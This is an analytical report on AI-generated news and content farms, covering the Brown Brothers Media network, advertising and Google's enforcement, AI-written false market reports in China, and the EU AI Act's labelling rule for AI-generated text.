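To estimate the farms' share of supply, researchers would need to know how many articles each farm and all other news sites publish. Farms' output varies widely. NewsGuard says they tend to publish dozens of articles a day, but Jordaan mentions one French site that plagiarised about 6,000 a day. At 30 articles a day each, 3,006 farms would publish about 90,000, and 15 sites like the French one would publish as many. Researchers would also have to run a detector on samples from both groups, because some articles on farms may be human-written and ordinary news sites publish AI articles too.

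Estimating exposure requires data on visits, which are available in France for part of Next's list. *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (Krug and Manach, 2025) covers the 251 sites, out of about 8,900, that had appeared among the 1,000 most recommended on Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles. Krug works for Médiamétrie, an audience measurement company that tracks the browsing of about 20,000 people, who visited 186 of the 251 sites between January and October 2025.

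In October the sites together reached 15.7 million people, nearly a quarter of the French population. If they were a single site, it would be the country's eighth-largest news site by monthly visitors. But visitors didn't stay long. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the published averages.

| France, average day in October 2025 | AI-generated sites | News sites |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 1.7 million | 17.3 million |
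| Time per visitor | 1 min 15 s | 11 min 14 s |
| Pages viewed | 4.4 million | 170.8 million |
| Total time | 36,000 hours | 3.2 million hours |
| Share of all pages viewed | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| Share of total time | 1.1% | 98.9% |

A quarter of the population visited at least one AI-generated site in a month, but these sites accounted for only about one page in 40 and one minute in 90. These figures measure AI-written news only approximately, because they leave out more than 8,600 other sites on the list and any AI articles on ordinary news sites, and they include human-written pages on sites that are only partly AI-generated. The missing sites would probably add little, since none had reached Discover's top 1,000 and 77% of visits to the measured sites came straight after a visit to Google.

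The French data also allow a check on DoubleVerify's figure. The French sites had about 4.4 million page views a day, or 135 million in October 2025. If each view produced seven ad requests, the sites would have generated about 945 million requests that month, more than DoubleVerify counted from all slop pages in September 2026. DoubleVerify probably measures only part of the traffic to AI-generated sites, or uses a narrower definition.

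In a second French study, most of the apparent rise in the audience of AI-generated sites came from a change in the list of sites. GESTE (2026) reported that these sites had 23 million visitors in April 2026, compared with 15.7 million in the first study, but the researchers had changed the selection to include sites recommended by Microsoft's MSN portal. According to Journal du Net's *Près de 4 français sur 10 consultent des sites d'information* (2026), the new selection of 232 sites already had 21.9 million visitors in April 2025, while the first study had given 14.8 million for that month. The audience of the 232 sites therefore grew by about 5% in a year.

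The percentages exaggerate the rise further because they are based on different population totals. The first study's 15.7 million was 24.5% of the French, which implies a population of about 64 million, while 23 million at 39.1% implies about 59 million. Of 64 million people, 23 million would be about 36%.

A few sites account for much of this audience. In October 2025, six of the French sites had more than 2 million monthly visitors each, while 87% had fewer than 250,000. In November 2026, Google removed nine domains from Discover in France for breaking its spam rules. Le Fil IA reports that those nine had supplied about 2% of the articles Discover showed there, when Next's list had about 20,000 sites.

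## Brown Brothers Media: how a network of machine-written sites earns money

Google Discover has brought readers to AI-written sites in other countries too. In a May 2025 press release, Brown Brothers Media, a Singapore-based publisher, claimed "over 50 million monthly pageviews" for its sites and credited Discover and Google Search. In September 2026, the technology news site Futurism reported that the company was buying established titles and filling them with AI-written articles, many under the names of invented authors.

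### From self-help blogs to business news

Three Australian brothers, Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, run the company, which dates from 2020. *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that its first sites were mostly the brothers' own, such as Hack Spirit and Ideapod. AV Club's *How one company got caught pumping out AI "journalism"*, which summarises the Futurism investigation, says the brothers moved to Vietnam, where living and labour were cheap. They paid gig workers there and elsewhere in Southeast Asia to write inexpensive articles until AI was good enough to replace the workers.

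Former insiders say the company dismissed a large share of its writers in 2024, according to *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026). That September, Justin Brown said in a YouTube video that AI would take many people's jobs and that writers should be "scared right now".

Harrison Dupré found that the company bought more websites, from established news sites to hobby blogs, as it automated its writing. They included Space Daily, the lifestyle site VegOut and Silicon Canals, a Dutch business site that had covered European startups and venture capital since 2014. Brown Brothers Media announced the Silicon Canals purchase in November 2025 as a six-figure deal for the site's assets. It said the editor-in-chief would stay and the editorial focus would not change. Less than a year later, Futurism named Silicon Canals among the formerly reputable titles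 the company was using to publish AI articles.

The founder of VegOut, who had run it for about ten years, said the new owners had turned it into "just another AI-written content website".

### What Futurism found

By Futurism's count, the network published many thousands of AI-generated articles a month. Even 4,000 a month would be about three times the rate at which AP published automated earnings stories in late 2015. AV Club reports that Futurism judged much of the sites' content to be entirely AI-generated, and that the sites often repeated the same content.

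Futurism also accuses the company of plagiarism, of publishing made-up reporting and first-hand accounts, and of giving invented authors false credentials as journalists and experts. Some of these authors had self-contradictory life stories. Such contradictions are good evidence that an author doesn't exist, and readers can check them without an AI detector. But they don't show whether a person or software wrote the articles, because people also write under false names.

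The company admitted to varying degrees that AI assisted its writing, but Futurism claimed much more. The volume of articles supports Futurism's account. If the former insiders are right about the dismissals, the company was publishing thousands of articles a month after losing many of the people who could have written them. How much the remaining staff checked is less clear, since a large output is only indirect evidence that they checked little.

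After Futurism began asking questions, the company started deleting large amounts of content, possibly because it knew the articles were indefensible or because its lawyers advised it to. Anyone who counts the articles now will find fewer than were online in the summer.

On 30 September 2026, thirteen days after the investigation appeared, Harrison Dupré and Christian reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that the company had stopped publishing, at least for the time being. At least one title later resumed. The Blog Herald, which names Brown Brothers Media as its publisher, lists an article dated 18 October under Justin Brown's byline on its *Justin Brown* page. The article is about readers who cancelled their subscriptions to *The Washington Post* and credits NPR, the American public radio network, for the figures. Nothing on the page indicates whether AI helped write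 it.

### Fifty million page views

The 50 million figure comes from the company, and Harrison Dupré and Christian caution that outsiders can't easily verify a site's traffic without its internal data. The press release doesn't list the sites it counted or explain how it counted views. Page views also overstate the number of readers, because one person who opens ten pages produces ten views, and some views may come from bots.

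Outside companies can estimate traffic by following a panel of volunteers, as Médiamétrie does in France with about 20,000 people. Each panelist represents roughly 3,200 of France's 64 million inhabitants, so a site with 16,000 monthly visitors would have about five visitors in the panel. One panelist more or fewer would change the estimate by a fifth. Panels work better for large sites than for a network whose readers are spread over many titles and countries.

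The company gave the same figure of 50 million in May and November 2025. Traffic that depends on Google usually changes a lot over six months, so the company seems more likely to have reused the number in its press releases than to have measured it again. The figure was also 16 months old when Futurism published its investigation, and the real number could have been much higher or lower by then.

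According to AV Club, Futurism's report puts the network's monthly page views above NPR's and nearly level with those of *The Washington Post*. If that comparison uses the company's own figure, it is no more reliable than that figure. Still, 50 million is not an absurd number for this kind of business. In October 2025, the 186 AI-generated sites measured in France, which had many different owners, received about 135 million page views in total.

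### Why an old title is worth buying

Search engines treat links from other sites as a sign of a website's reputation. An older site has usually collected more of these links than one that appeared last week. The links still point to the same address after a sale, whatever the new owner publishes there.

Nebojša Vujinović, a Serbian DJ who runs AI-written sites, explained his method in WNYC Studios' *Meet the Serbian DJ Running an AI Clickbait Business*. He searches domain auctions for defunct websites and buys up to ten a day, because a site that other sites already link to has a better chance of ranking in search results. His sites include The Hairpin, once a women's magazine, and pope2you.net, a former official site of Pope Benedict XVI. According to the programme, the practice is apparently legal.

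Brown Brothers Media also bought sites that were still operating, which cost more. One of them, Silicon Canals, came with readers, an archive and a name that people in its field recognised. A reader who saw that name above a headline would have had no particular reason to suspect that the site had been sold.

Some buyers also use the old writers' names. In 2024 the new owner of The Unofficial Apple Weblog, a defunct technology blog, published new articles under the names of its former staff. 404 Media's *A Beloved Tech Blog Is Now Publishing AI Articles* reports that they included the journalist Christina Warren, whose photograph the owner replaced with an AI-generated one. After Warren threatened legal action, the byline changed to "Mary Brown", according to Slashdot's *iLounge and the Unofficial Apple Weblog Are Back*. Slashdot explains the use of real names by saying that Google tracks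 authors and gives more weight to those with a reputation in a subject. That would give owners a reason to take real names, and perhaps to give invented authors impressive credentials, but this owner's motive is not known.

### How Google brings the readers

Most of Brown Brothers' traffic seemed to come from Google, as the company's own press release suggests. Google Search users type in what they want and choose from a list, while Discover, which Columbia Journalism Review describes as personalised content in Google's smartphone app, shows people articles they haven't asked for. The "For You" tab in Google News also selects stories for each user.

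A publisher can reach far more people through a feed than through search, because readers don't have to think of the subject first. The publisher relies mostly on the headline and picture to attract them. Harrison Dupré and Christian found Brown Brothers titles at the top of the "For You" tab, often with extremely long headlines that they describe as emotionally manipulative. The sites also published many slight variations on the same story, which crowded out other journalism.

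Publishing several versions of an article makes sense if nobody can predict which one a feed will pick up. If each version has an independent 1% chance of reaching a large audience, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. A newspaper would have to pay someone to write the other nine, and its readers would probably complain, but an AI-written site can produce them for almost nothing.

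### How a page view becomes money

Programmatic advertising is the automated buying of advertising space. The ad request for each empty space usually includes information about the page and the visitor. Advertisers' software decides within a fraction of a second how much to bid, and the winning ad appears while the page loads. The site's owner receives part of the price, and the companies that run the auction keep the rest.

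The advertiser typically sets a budget, a target audience and perhaps a list of sites to avoid. It doesn't approve each site, so a car maker's ads aimed at people interested in startups might appear on Silicon Canals whether reporters or software wrote the articles.

*How Big Brands Support Unreliable AI-Generated Sites*, by Brewster, Fishman and Xu, describes a NewsGuard analysis that found ads from major global brands on AI-generated news sites. Software appeared to have placed the ads, and Google had placed most of them. The analysis covered these sites in general, so it doesn't show which brands advertised with Brown Brothers Media. But it does show that a site can earn money from well-known companies without sales staff or a relationship with an advertiser.

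Google therefore both sends readers to the sites and earns a fee on the ads it places there, even though its search rules are supposed to keep readers from finding the worst sites.

Other owners don't rely on this kind of advertising. Waugh (2026), in *Staff journalists sacked and misleadingly replaced with AI writers*, reports that Clickout Media took over several gaming sites, including The Escapist and Videogamer. It is believed to have dismissed as many as 20 staff, and two of the writers who replaced them had made-up names, biographies and pictures. Videogamer's staff and freelancers said the new owner had begun loading the sites with AI-written stories about casinos. Gambling companies often pay for each customer a site sends them, so a casino article can earn more than its page views would bring in from advertising.

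### When an article pays for itself

Nobody outside Brown Brothers Media knows what its articles cost or earn. DoubleVerify, however, estimated that the operators of AutoBait, the network of more than 200 AI-written sites, spent less than $2.25 on each article page, as Axios reports. The number of views an article needs to cover its cost is

> break-even views = cost of the article / revenue per thousand views × 1,000

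If a site earns $5 per thousand views, an invented but plausible figure, a $2.25 article breaks even at 450 views. A gig worker's $10 article needs 2,000 views, and a freelance journalist's $100 article needs 20,000. The brothers' earlier business with gig workers could therefore already make money from modest audiences, and AI further reduced the number of views an article needed.

Most articles can fail to reach even 450 views without sinking the business. The next table follows 1,000 invented articles, each costing $2.25.

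| Views per article | Number of articles | Cost | Revenue at $5 per thousand views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 950 | $2,137.50 | $95 |
| 2,000 | 49 | $110.25 | $490 |
| 400,000 | 1 | $2.25 | $2,000 |
| All | 1,000 | $2,250 | $2,585 |

Here 95% of the articles lose money, but the batch makes a profit of $335. If the single hit had also drawn only 20 views, the batch would have lost about $1,665. At $100 an article, the same 1,000 articles would have cost $100,000, and no one would publish them for an audience of this size.

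The most-viewed 0.1% of the site's articles get 77% of its views, so almost every article in a random sample would be one that hardly anyone had opened.

The owner also has to recover the price of the site. Suppose a company buys a business title for $200,000, publishes 1,000 articles a month at $2.25 each, and gets 2 million views a month. It earns $10,000 in advertising and spends $2,250 on articles, which leaves $7,750 a month. At that rate, the company recovers the purchase price in almost 26 months. With 10 million monthly views, it would take just over four months.

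Brown Brothers Media announced its purchase of Silicon Canals only about ten months before Futurism's investigation. The company hasn't published the traffic figures needed to estimate whether it had recovered its money by then. The 50 million monthly views it claimed for all its sites would bring in $250,000 a month at $5 per thousand, before salaries and other costs.

### Google's rule on mass-produced pages

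In 2024, 404 Media's *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles* showed that AI copies of other outlets' stories were appearing in Google News. Google told 404 Media that it looks at the quality of content regardless of how it is produced, but that it counts automatically generated content made primarily for ranking as spam.

In March 2024 Google widened this into a rule against "scaled content abuse". The rule covers large numbers of pages made mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users, whether software or people write them. Google also introduced a rule against buying expired domains mainly to exploit their old reputation. The second rule could cover Vujinović's dead websites, but Silicon Canals was still operating when it changed owners.

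The main rule is hard to apply because it depends on purpose, which nobody can determine from a single page. AP also produces thousands of articles from a template, and investors evidently find them useful. Google has to infer purpose from other signs, such as a site suddenly publishing far more than before or running ten versions of one story.

At first Google gave Futurism only a generic comment about Brown Brothers Media and didn't appear to take lasting action. About two weeks after the investigation appeared, the sites had vanished from Google News and were very hard to find in Google Search, according to Madata.GR's *Σκάνδαλο στην αμερικανική δημοσιογραφία με εταιρεία που αγόραζε site* (2026), a Greek news report. Even a search for a site's exact name turned up only its social media accounts, mentions on other sites or unrelated businesses with the same name.

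That is strong evidence that Google removed or heavily demoted the sites. A site that stops publishing will normally still appear when someone searches for its name. The owner could also have told search engines not to list the sites, but a company that depended on Google traffic had little reason to. It isn't clear whether the company stopped publishing because its traffic had collapsed or for some other reason.

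In the cases reporters have described, Google often acted only after they asked about a site or published a story. Two of the sites in 404 Media's 2024 report apparently disappeared from certain search results after the outlet contacted Google. These cases may overstate how reactive enforcement is, because journalists are unlikely to write about a content farm that Google's automatic systems demote before anyone has heard of it. Outsiders can't judge how well the rule works unless Google publishes how many news sites it demotes and how long each had been running.

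### BNN Breaking and the South Florida Standard

BNN Breaking built a new brand instead of buying old ones. It looked like an international news service, and major outlets cited its stories. In 2024, *The New York Times* reported that it was using AI to rework other publishers' articles. An Irish broadcaster accused BNN of defamation after it ran the broadcaster's photograph with a story about someone else's trial for alleged sexual misconduct. Microsoft's MSN portal carried the story, so the mistake reached people who had never visited BNN.

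BNN largely stopped publishing in early April 2024, and a site called Trimfeed became active shortly afterwards. Pixel Envy's *BNN Breaking Was an A.I. Sham* found many of the same bylines on both sites, and several X accounts that had promoted BNN began promoting Trimfeed. The blog suggests that Google may have demoted BNN in March and that Trimfeed was an attempt to get around the demotion. The timing fits this explanation, but Google didn't confirm it. Trimfeed also stopped publishing after the *Times* reporters established the connection.

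The South Florida Standard presented itself as a local news outlet and hid its owners. Brown Brothers Media announced its purchases in press releases, and at least one of its sites, The Blog Herald, names the company in its footer. Someone who wants a correction or has a legal claim can write to an address in Singapore. When a site hides its owner, that person must first find out whom to contact, and readers can't tell whether a local story serves anyone's commercial or political interests.

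Moving to a new domain is also a much cheaper way to escape a demotion than buying a site for six figures. BNN could move to Trimfeed and lose little except its links. If Google has permanently demoted Silicon Canals, Brown Brothers Media has lost most of what it paid for.

### Who is harmed

False statements about real people and organisations are the best-documented harm. Techdirt's *slop journalism* page includes a June 2026 complaint from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. In two months, a site called News-USA Today had quoted five EFF experts who do not exist. The EFF can prove this from its staff list, and Warren could likewise prove that the new articles on The Unofficial Apple Weblog were not hers. The broadcaster accuses BNN of defamation, but only a court can decide whether BNN broke the law.

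Journalists have also published well-documented examples of copying. 404 Media reviewed several AI copies in Google News, and Semafor found similar overlaps when it compared Investing.com, an established financial site, side by side with its competitors. Futurism's charge of plagiarism against Brown Brothers Media is based on its own investigation. These examples prove that copying happens, but not how common it is among the thousands of articles on a network.

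Original publishers' losses are mostly inferred. Suppose a newspaper spends $500 on a story that would have drawn 100,000 views and earned $500. Ten AI copies draw 30,000 views between them, half of which would otherwise have gone to the newspaper. The newspaper loses 15,000 views and $75, so the story no longer covers its cost. Together, the copies cost $22.50 to make and earn $150.

The arithmetic assumes that half of the readers would have found the original. If the copies mostly reach people who would never have seen it, the newspaper loses very little. Harrison Dupré and Christian's screenshots show Brown Brothers titles above other publishers' stories in Google News, which makes some loss likely, but nobody appears to have measured it. Advertisers also lose something if they pay to appear beside articles they would have avoided, though people who see the ads may still buy the product.

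There are documented cases of other outlets reusing BNN's stories. Once a larger outlet has cited a false claim, correcting or even deleting it on the original site won't reach everyone who read it. Chatbots could spread false claims in the same way, since Graphite found that ChatGPT and Perplexity cite some AI-generated articles. But those may include accurate articles on well-run sites, so it is still an inference that chatbots regularly repeat false claims from content farms.

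## False market reports written with AI

A content farm needs a very large audience to earn much from advertising. Someone who publishes a false report about a company and trades on it could earn more from a few thousand readers, if enough of them trade too.

A false market report can cost investors money only if someone publishes it, people or trading software act on it, the price moves, and some investors trade at the wrong price before a correction arrives. Suppose a false article says that Harrow Tools' warehouse has burned down, and the shares fall from $10 to $9. An hour later the company denies the story and the price returns to $10. Investors who didn't trade during that hour have lost nothing, but one who sold 100 shares at $9 has lost $100 to the buyer.

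### Seventeen articles about soda ash

On 3 August 2026 the Sichuan bureau of China's securities regulator announced a penalty against a private investor for articles he had published in November 2023. The articles were about soda ash, a raw material for glass that Chinese traders buy and sell through futures, which are contracts for delivery at a fixed price on a later date. The fullest account of the decision is *用AI编造“小作文”，监管出手重罚* (2026), a report in the China Securities Journal (中国证券报). "Little essays" (小作文) in the headline is slang for market rumours.

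On 28 November the investor posted four similar articles on Baidu's publishing platform in about two hours. They claimed that a boiler had failed at a listed company in Inner Mongolia and that repairs would take at least half a year. On the evening of 30 November he posted 13 more in 42 minutes, claiming that an earthquake had damaged the company's factory. He had collected rumours about the company online and used an AI tool to turn them into articles.

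The first batch of articles had 2,061 reads by the day after it appeared, and the second had 6,733. One article drew 85% of the reads in the first batch, and another drew a third of the reads in the second. As with the Brown Brothers titles, posting many versions improves the chance that one of them spreads.

Some readers asked the company about the claims on a Shenzhen Stock Exchange website, and at least one complained to the regulator. The company replied on 1 December that the earthquake had not affected production, according to 安's *四川一男子2年前用AI编造“小作文”被追查* (2026).

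The investor was trading soda ash futures over the same period and made 85,028.85 yuan after fees, or about $12,000. The bureau confiscated this profit and fined him another 400,000 yuan, for a total of about 485,000 yuan. It applied Article 16 of the Futures and Derivatives Law, which forbids disrupting the futures market by making up or spreading false or misleading information. 金融界's report on the penalty, *孙哲元编造、传播虚假信息被罚没48.5万元* (2026), carries a notice that AI generated it from third-party data, and it gives the amounts correctly.

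The investor argued in his defence that the articles had no real effect on the market and that his profit didn't come from them. 王's *重罚！用AI批量编造“小作文”获利八万五，“95后”个人投资者被没收全部所得还罚款四十万元* (2026) reports that the bureau found a complete causal chain behind the profit. The more detailed account by 中国证券报 gives narrower reasoning, in which the bureau followed the regulator's standard method and treated any profit from futures trading during the violation as illegal.

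That may be enough for a penalty, but it doesn't show that the articles moved the price. Neither account gives the price of soda ash before and after the articles appeared, and the profit alone isn't enough to calculate the change. A trader with contracts to buy 1,000 tonnes needs a rise of 85 yuan a tonne to make 85,000 yuan, while one with contracts for 10,000 tonnes needs a rise of only 8.5 yuan. The rumours were also circulating before the investor rewrote them, so they could have moved the price without his articles.

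AI probably saved him some time, but a person can write a false report about soda ash without it. 王 describes a 2023 case in which another investor took a real news story about iron ore regulation, replaced the key words with "soda ash", and was fined 200,000 yuan.

### The fall in iFlytek's shares

Unlike the soda ash case, the iFlytek case has price data. On Wednesday 24 May 2023, shares in the Chinese speech-recognition company fell by more than 9% during the day and closed down 4.26%, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese artificial intelligence firm iFlytek blames chatbot-generated article*. An article accusing iFlytek of illegally collecting users' data for AI research had been circulating online. The newspaper also gives Friday's closing price, and the prices for Tuesday and Thursday can be calculated from the percentages.

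| iFlytek shares, May 2023 | Price in yuan | Compared with Tuesday's close |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday's close | 59.09 | |
| Wednesday's low | below 53.77 | more than 9% lower |
| Wednesday's close | 56.57 | 4.3% lower |
| Thursday's close | 55.61 | 5.9% lower |
| Friday's close | 56.63 | 4.2% lower |

If the article had caused the whole fall and everyone had then believed iFlytek's denial, the price should have returned to about 59 yuan. The price recovered more than half of the loss on Wednesday but was still 4% lower on Friday. The article may therefore explain the sudden dip better than the lasting decline, unless some investors still believed the accusation.

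The South China Morning Post gives no other explanation for that day's fall, but the share price often moved this much. It had risen by more than 70% since January. On 10 April it had fallen 10%, the exchange's daily limit, after a newspaper linked to China's cabinet warned of a bubble in AI shares (Zhang, 2023, *China AI Stocks Tumble in Shanghai, Shenzhen on Bubble Warning*). In October it fell again, by nearly 10%, which *iFlytek claims its enhanced LLM is on par with GPT-3.5* (TechNode, 2023) links to reports that iFlytek's educational tablet contained an article criticising Mao Zedong.

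Small investors were the first to blame AI. In two questions on iFlytek's investor relations website, they attributed a fall in the company's share price to an article that they said had turned out to be AI-generated. The company agreed but didn't name the chatbot. Caixin's *Iflytek Stock Plunges After Chatbot Cries Foul* (2023) describes a viral screenshot in which a user had asked a chatbot to "write a warning of major risks for Iflytek". The logo in the screenshot closely resembled that of Baidu's ERNIE Bot.

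A visible prompt is better evidence of AI writing than a detector's result, although anyone can fake a screenshot. The evidence that the article lowered the share price is weaker, because it rests on what investors and the company said afterwards. iFlytek also stood to benefit from this explanation, which drew attention away from its handling of users' data. To test it, researchers would need to know when the screenshot began to spread. If the shares started falling first, the article can't have started the fall.

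### Fake financial news before ChatGPT

Most research on large numbers of false articles concerns text that people wrote. Liu and Moss (2022) studied 125,475 Seeking Alpha articles from 2006 to 2018 in *The Role of Accounting Information in an Era of Fake News*. The data end four years before ChatGPT's release, although the paper did not appear in a journal until December 2024. Shah's *AI slop*, a guide for investors from the research firm Edison, cites the paper in a discussion of AI-generated misinformation without mentioning that its data predate ChatGPT.

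Nobody had checked the facts in all those articles, so Betty Liu and Austin Moss used software that estimates from the wording whether a writer intends to deceive. Earlier research had found that dishonest writers refer to themselves less and give fewer details of time and place. Other researchers had calibrated the method on 171 articles that companies had secretly paid for and 334 ordinary articles by the same authors.

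The software classed 2.5% of the articles as fake. It reportedly mislabels less than 1% of genuine articles and misses less than 10% of fake ones. If both error rates were at those limits, the correction formula for AI detectors would give a true share of (0.025 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01 − 0.10), or about 1.7%, and about two in five of the "fake" labels would be wrong. The method might also do badly on today's articles, because language models may rarely refer to themselves in either true or false articles.

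Liu and Moss found fewer fakes about companies that were easier to check. "Fake news authors choose firms that are hard to understand," Moss says in University of Colorado Boulder's *The rising threat of fake news in financial markets* (2025). An article was 8% less likely to be fake with a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of forecasts the company's managers had issued in the past year, and 10% less likely with the same increase in the readability of its annual report. These reductions are relative, so an 8% drop means about 23 fakes per 1,000 articles instead of 25.

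The timing of the articles fits this explanation. The number of fake articles peaked the day before a company announced its earnings, when investors were paying attention but couldn't yet check a claim against the new figures. It returned to its usual level within two days of the announcement. Genuine articles peaked the day after the announcement and stayed numerous for eight days.

These are correlations, and companies that issue many forecasts may differ from others in ways that also deter fraudsters. Liu and Moss tested this by comparing companies with similar size, analyst coverage and past results, and most of the findings held. The link disappeared for fake articles that didn't discuss accounting, as expected if accounting information discourages the fakes.

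False articles written by people have moved prices. In 2018 a pseudonymous author on Seeking Alpha wrote that "310% of 2017 earnings could be made-up" at Farmland Partners, an American property company, and its shares fell by about 40%. The author and others had already bet that the shares would fall. The company denied the claims and won a lawsuit after three years.

Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2023), in *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation*, found that fraudulent articles raised both prices and trading by small investors. Once the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) exposed the fraud, small investors traded less on genuine news from the same websites. For small companies, trading volume fell by 23.5%. If readers react the same way to AI-written fakes, honest writers could lose some of their influence.

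### Does cheap text change the fraud?

The table compares the soda ash, iFlytek and Farmland Partners cases with the steps from publication to loss. It also includes Galena Biopharma, a drug company that a fake Seeking Alpha article praised.

| Case | AI-written? | Who picked it up | Price move | Losses before correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soda ash, 2023 | Yes, according to the regulator | 8,794 reads, questions to the company | Not shown | Not shown |
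| iFlytek, 2023 | Yes, according to investors and the company | Many people shared the screenshot | More than 9% down, then a partial recovery | Likely for those who sold near the low, if the article caused the dip |
| Farmland Partners, 2018 | No | Seeking Alpha readers | About 40% down | Likely for those who sold in the panic |
| Galena Biopharma, before 2014 | No | Seeking Alpha readers | 20% down after another author exposed the false claims | Likely for those who bought at the inflated price |

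Neither AI case clearly includes all four steps, though both older cases probably do. There is also no evidence that trading software reacted to the text in either AI case.

This supports the sceptical view that false reports moved markets long before AI and that poor writing never held fraudsters back. A trusted source can matter more than good prose. Shah recounts how, in January 2024, hackers took over the SEC's account on X and made the price of Bitcoin swing wildly with one short message announcing that the agency had approved a Bitcoin fund.

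Sceptics also argue that corrections come quickly. iFlytek responded the day its shares fell, and the soda ash company denied the earthquake damage the day after the articles appeared. But Farmland Partners' denial didn't prevent the panic, and a correction doesn't reverse the sales investors have already made.

The main reply to the sceptics is that cheap text makes obscure companies worth targeting. Suppose a fraudster can put only $5,000 into a small company's shares without moving the price, and a false article has a one in ten chance of raising it by 5%. The expected gain is $25. If trading the shares costs 0.3%, or $15, an article that costs $100 to write loses $90 on average, while one that costs $1 earns $9. The fraudster could repeat this with hundreds of companies.

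Trading costs could still make the fraud unprofitable. Shares in obscure companies often have wide bid-ask spreads, and if buying and then selling the shares costs 1% instead of 0.3%, the fraudster loses $26 even with the cheap article. Each further attempt also raises the chance of being caught.

Liu and Moss's results support only part of the reply. Fraudsters did prefer companies that were hard to understand, but companies with more press coverage were more likely to be the subject of fake articles. A false report about a company that nobody follows may have no readers to deceive. This could change if AI also makes it easier to find or create an audience. The known AI cases can't settle the question, because people are less likely to notice a false report about an obscure company.

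### Warnings and fines

Shah quotes a warning from American state regulators, who expected more fraudsters to use AI in 2025 for graphics, videos and other content that would "create the illusion of legitimacy". The Bank of England has noted that rules against market manipulation already exist. Chinese regulators have taken the same approach, applying a general ban on false information to text written with AI. 第一财经's *AI生成3000字股市谣言被处罚”上热搜，监管提醒AI不是“挡箭牌* (2026) reports on a penalty for a 3,000-character stock rumour generated with AI and the regulators' reminder that AI is no "shield" against punishment.

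China's securities regulator announced several penalties for market rumours in 2026 and is working with the police and the internet regulator, according to the state broadcaster's report *用AI编“小作文”炒期货！他被罚约48.5万元* (央视财经, 2026). It is unclear how many of the rumours involved AI. In May, the securities regulator's Beijing bureau fined two people 200,000 and 250,000 yuan for false articles about a listed company's chip orders. 安 counts this as an AI case, but 王 says only that one of the two wrote the first article and the other rewrote it.

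Public databases don't remove this uncertainty. The OECD lists both the soda ash and iFlytek cases in its monitor of AI incidents. Its iFlytek entry, *AI-Generated Fake Article Causes iFlytek Stock Crash and Sparks Legal Dispute* (2023), attributes the fall to the article. The entry's summary, which the OECD labels as AI-generated, dates the event to 2024 instead of 2023.

The two people in the chip case made 119.83 and 173.70 yuan, so the fines were more than a thousand times their gains. The fine in the soda ash case was less than five times the profit. Someone who expected to make 85,000 yuan, but to forfeit it and pay another 400,000 if caught, would profit on average if the chance of being caught was below about 17.5%. Enforcement was slow. The Sichuan bureau notified the investor that it had opened a case in January 2026, more than two years after the articles appeared.

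## Disclosure rules: the EU AI Act and labels on AI-written news

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required publishers to tell readers when AI generated certain texts, even if every word is true. Chinese regulators, by contrast, fined the author of the soda ash articles for false claims, under a rule that would also cover false claims written by hand. The EU rule exempts text that a person has checked, so researchers who counted labels instead of using a detector would miss much of the AI writing at well-run newspapers.

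### What Article 50(4) requires

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Under Article 50(4), which the European Commission's *Article 50* page reproduces, anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or manipulate text must disclose this if the text is "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". Publishers don't need a label if someone has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

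The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these terms. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the law. They count financial developments as matters of public interest if they may be a subject of public debate, and they treat articles for paying subscribers as published, so most market news would qualify.

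The review must include fact-checking, and the reviewer must know the subject. Correcting the grammar or having a second AI system check the first isn't enough. If AI substantially changes the text after an editor has approved it, the exception no longer applies. The publisher must also make it easy to find out who is responsible and how to contact them. A voluntary code of practice from June 2026 lets media companies that sign it rely on their existing editorial procedures (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*).

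When the Act requires a label, readers must be able to see it without taking any special action. The notice on *The Wall Street Journal*'s AI summaries would probably not comply, because it appears only after readers click an icon. But the *Journal* wouldn't need a label if its editors check the summaries.

The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, left Article 50(4) unchanged and gave publishers no extra time to comply. It changed the paragraph on codes of practice and gave developers of existing AI systems until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty to mark their output in a form that software can read. Publishers don't have to label texts published before 2 August, but they must label an unchecked text that AI generated in July if they publish it in September.

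### Three publishers, one rule

Three hypothetical publishers show what the rule covers. A news agency fills templates with company results, a newspaper has an editor check AI drafts, and a site run from outside the EU posts a language model's output without anyone reading it first. All their articles are about matters of public interest.

| Publisher | Articles a day | Machine-generated | Label required in the EU |
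|---|---|---|---|
| Template-driven agency | 300 | 300 | 0, probably |
| Newspaper with AI drafts | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| Unattended site | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 400 |

The rule probably doesn't apply to the agency, because its software isn't legally an AI system. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) explains that the definition should not cover software that runs only on rules written by people. The boundary is unclear, and Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) finds contradictions in the official guidance on it. If the agency added a language model to explain each company's results, it would have to label those stories or have someone check them.

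A newspaper that publishes 100 AI drafts doesn't have to label them as long as its editor checks the facts and can reject a draft. If the editor only tidied the prose, all 100 would need labels.

The unattended site has to label everything. The rule applies to publishers outside the EU if they foresee that people in the EU will use the output, and the owner of a French-language site written for Google Discover could hardly deny foreseeing that. But national authorities have to find the owner before they can enforce the rule. If the site ignores it, counting labels would give a total of zero, even though software wrote 80% of the articles.

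The duty to disclose falls on whoever decides to use the AI system, and the guidelines exclude those who merely pass on other people's AI-generated content. A newspaper that prints an AI-written press release unchanged might therefore not have to label it, although the company that issued it might have to. This gap could be large, because so many press releases now contain AI-generated text.

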